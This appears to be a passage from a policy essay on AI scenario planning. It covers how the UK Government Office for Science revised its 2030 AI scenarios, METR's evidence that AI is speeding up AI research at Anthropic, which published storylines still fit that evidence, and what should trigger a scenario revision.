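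Scenario teams also have to decide which scenarios go in the table. If an adviser added a world in which AI disabled most hospitals at once, the worst-case rule could justify almost any expense. Sarma and colleagues describe this difficulty in the argument that governments should plan for early arrival because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Taken to extremes, that argument can justify nearly any precaution. But leaving out the hospital scenario amounts to judging it too unlikely to matter. Teams should at least explain how they decided which scenarios were too unlikely to include.

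Robust plans are most attractive when they are cheap and officials can change them later. Training government staff to test AI systems would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. A strict licensing regime that took effect next year would be much harder to justify without some estimate of how likely the earlier date is, because it would impose large costs immediately and might not protect anyone for decades.

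### How the British set changed

Even good probability estimates go out of date. In 2022, Kilian's respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power were in the 2030s.

Storylines go out of date too. In 2023, the Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios for 2030. It published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. It explained that AI had become much more capable, that investment and use had grown, and that the politics had changed. The largest technology companies had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. China had become the leader in open-weight models, and the United States had shifted its policy from safety towards growth.

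The office kept its method and most of its critical uncertainties, but it separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI and how it affects their jobs are different questions. It rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
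| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| – | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

The office dropped the AI Disappoints scenario because it now thinks AI is unlikely to conclusively disappoint. Its slowest scenario therefore includes more progress than before.

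Comparing scores across the two sets can be misleading because the office measures each score relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. Open Frontier's capability score fell by two points, but a score of 1 in the new set still means AI much more capable than the systems of 2026. A department that tested a policy in AI Wild West can't tell from the scores whether Open Frontier has stronger or weaker AI, so it would have to compare the two texts and probably repeat the test.

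### Which storylines still fit

New evidence came five months after the British revision. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause.

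The estimate may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up on the index, so ordinary noise in the scores is unlikely to explain the speed-up.

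CFG's Plateau scenario, in which developers run short of data and money by late 2026, fits this evidence worst. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. A team could still use the scenario's account of how dangerous models spread, but the slowdown would have to begin later, when AI is much stronger.

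Progress Stalls, the slowest OECD scenario, has a similar problem. Its evidence ends in October 2025, the month when the acceleration began, according to METR. The two slow British scenarios fit better because their slowdowns begin after 2028. One fast year makes them less likely but does not contradict them.

The evidence is more favourable to *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi calculates that progress is several months ahead of that story. Less than a year earlier, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own forecast for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. Opinions about timing moved in both directions, but the causal story, in which AI speeds up AI research, stayed the same and has held up best. Readers who had dismissed the scenario because its date looked too early would have discarded that causal story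 as well.

Even so, METR studied only one company, and a twofold speed-up is short of the threefold speed-up that CFG uses to define automated AI research. A scenario team should treat the finding as a strong reason to review its assumptions about pace, but deleting every slower scenario would be premature.

### What should trigger a revision

Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers in advance for revising scenarios. They suggest revising scenarios with long timelines once AI can complete weeks-long software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed at the time about what they meant.

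The scenarios' software trigger shows how quickly they age. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was already citing early signs that AI could do tasks lasting weeks. Whether that meets the trigger depends on how many projects the AI must complete, who chooses them and how often it must succeed.

Both recommendations make sense if a trigger starts a review without deciding the response in advance. The first two triggers below are adapted from theirs, and the others are illustrative.

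| What happens | What the team reviews |
|---|---|
| AI completes half of a private set of software projects that take people several weeks | Levels of AI capability |
| AI does more than half of the research work at two leading developers | Pace of progress, and whether the description of society still holds |
| The lag of open-weight models halves or doubles for six months | Challenges to mitigation |
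| The time organisations take to repair serious flaws halves or doubles | Challenges to adaptation |
| Evidence contradicts an assumption that drives a storyline | The storyline's starting point and causes |

The last trigger would have caught the Plateau's assumption that progress levels off, since the whole 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up is above 1.

Somebody outside the AI companies should decide whether a trigger has occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the company's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A scenario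 team that relied on company announcements might start its review months late.

But frequent revision would make studies harder to compare. If a set of AI scenarios changed every six months, two economists might publish different results only because they used different editions, and a slow modelling project could be out of date before it was finished.

A reasonable compromise would be to revise some parts more often than others. The team could keep the storylines and model input tables fixed for two years, unless a trigger showed that one of them no longer made sense. It could publish dated likelihoods and current indicator values separately and update them every few months. Planners would then get recent likelihoods without modellers having to start again.

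When the team releases a new edition, at least one modelling group should run both the old and the new one. Suppose its model gives a GDP gain of 8% with the old inputs and 11% with the new ones, while another group reports 14% using the new edition. Half of the gap between 8% and 14% comes from the change of edition, but someone who saw only those two figures might attribute all of it to the models.
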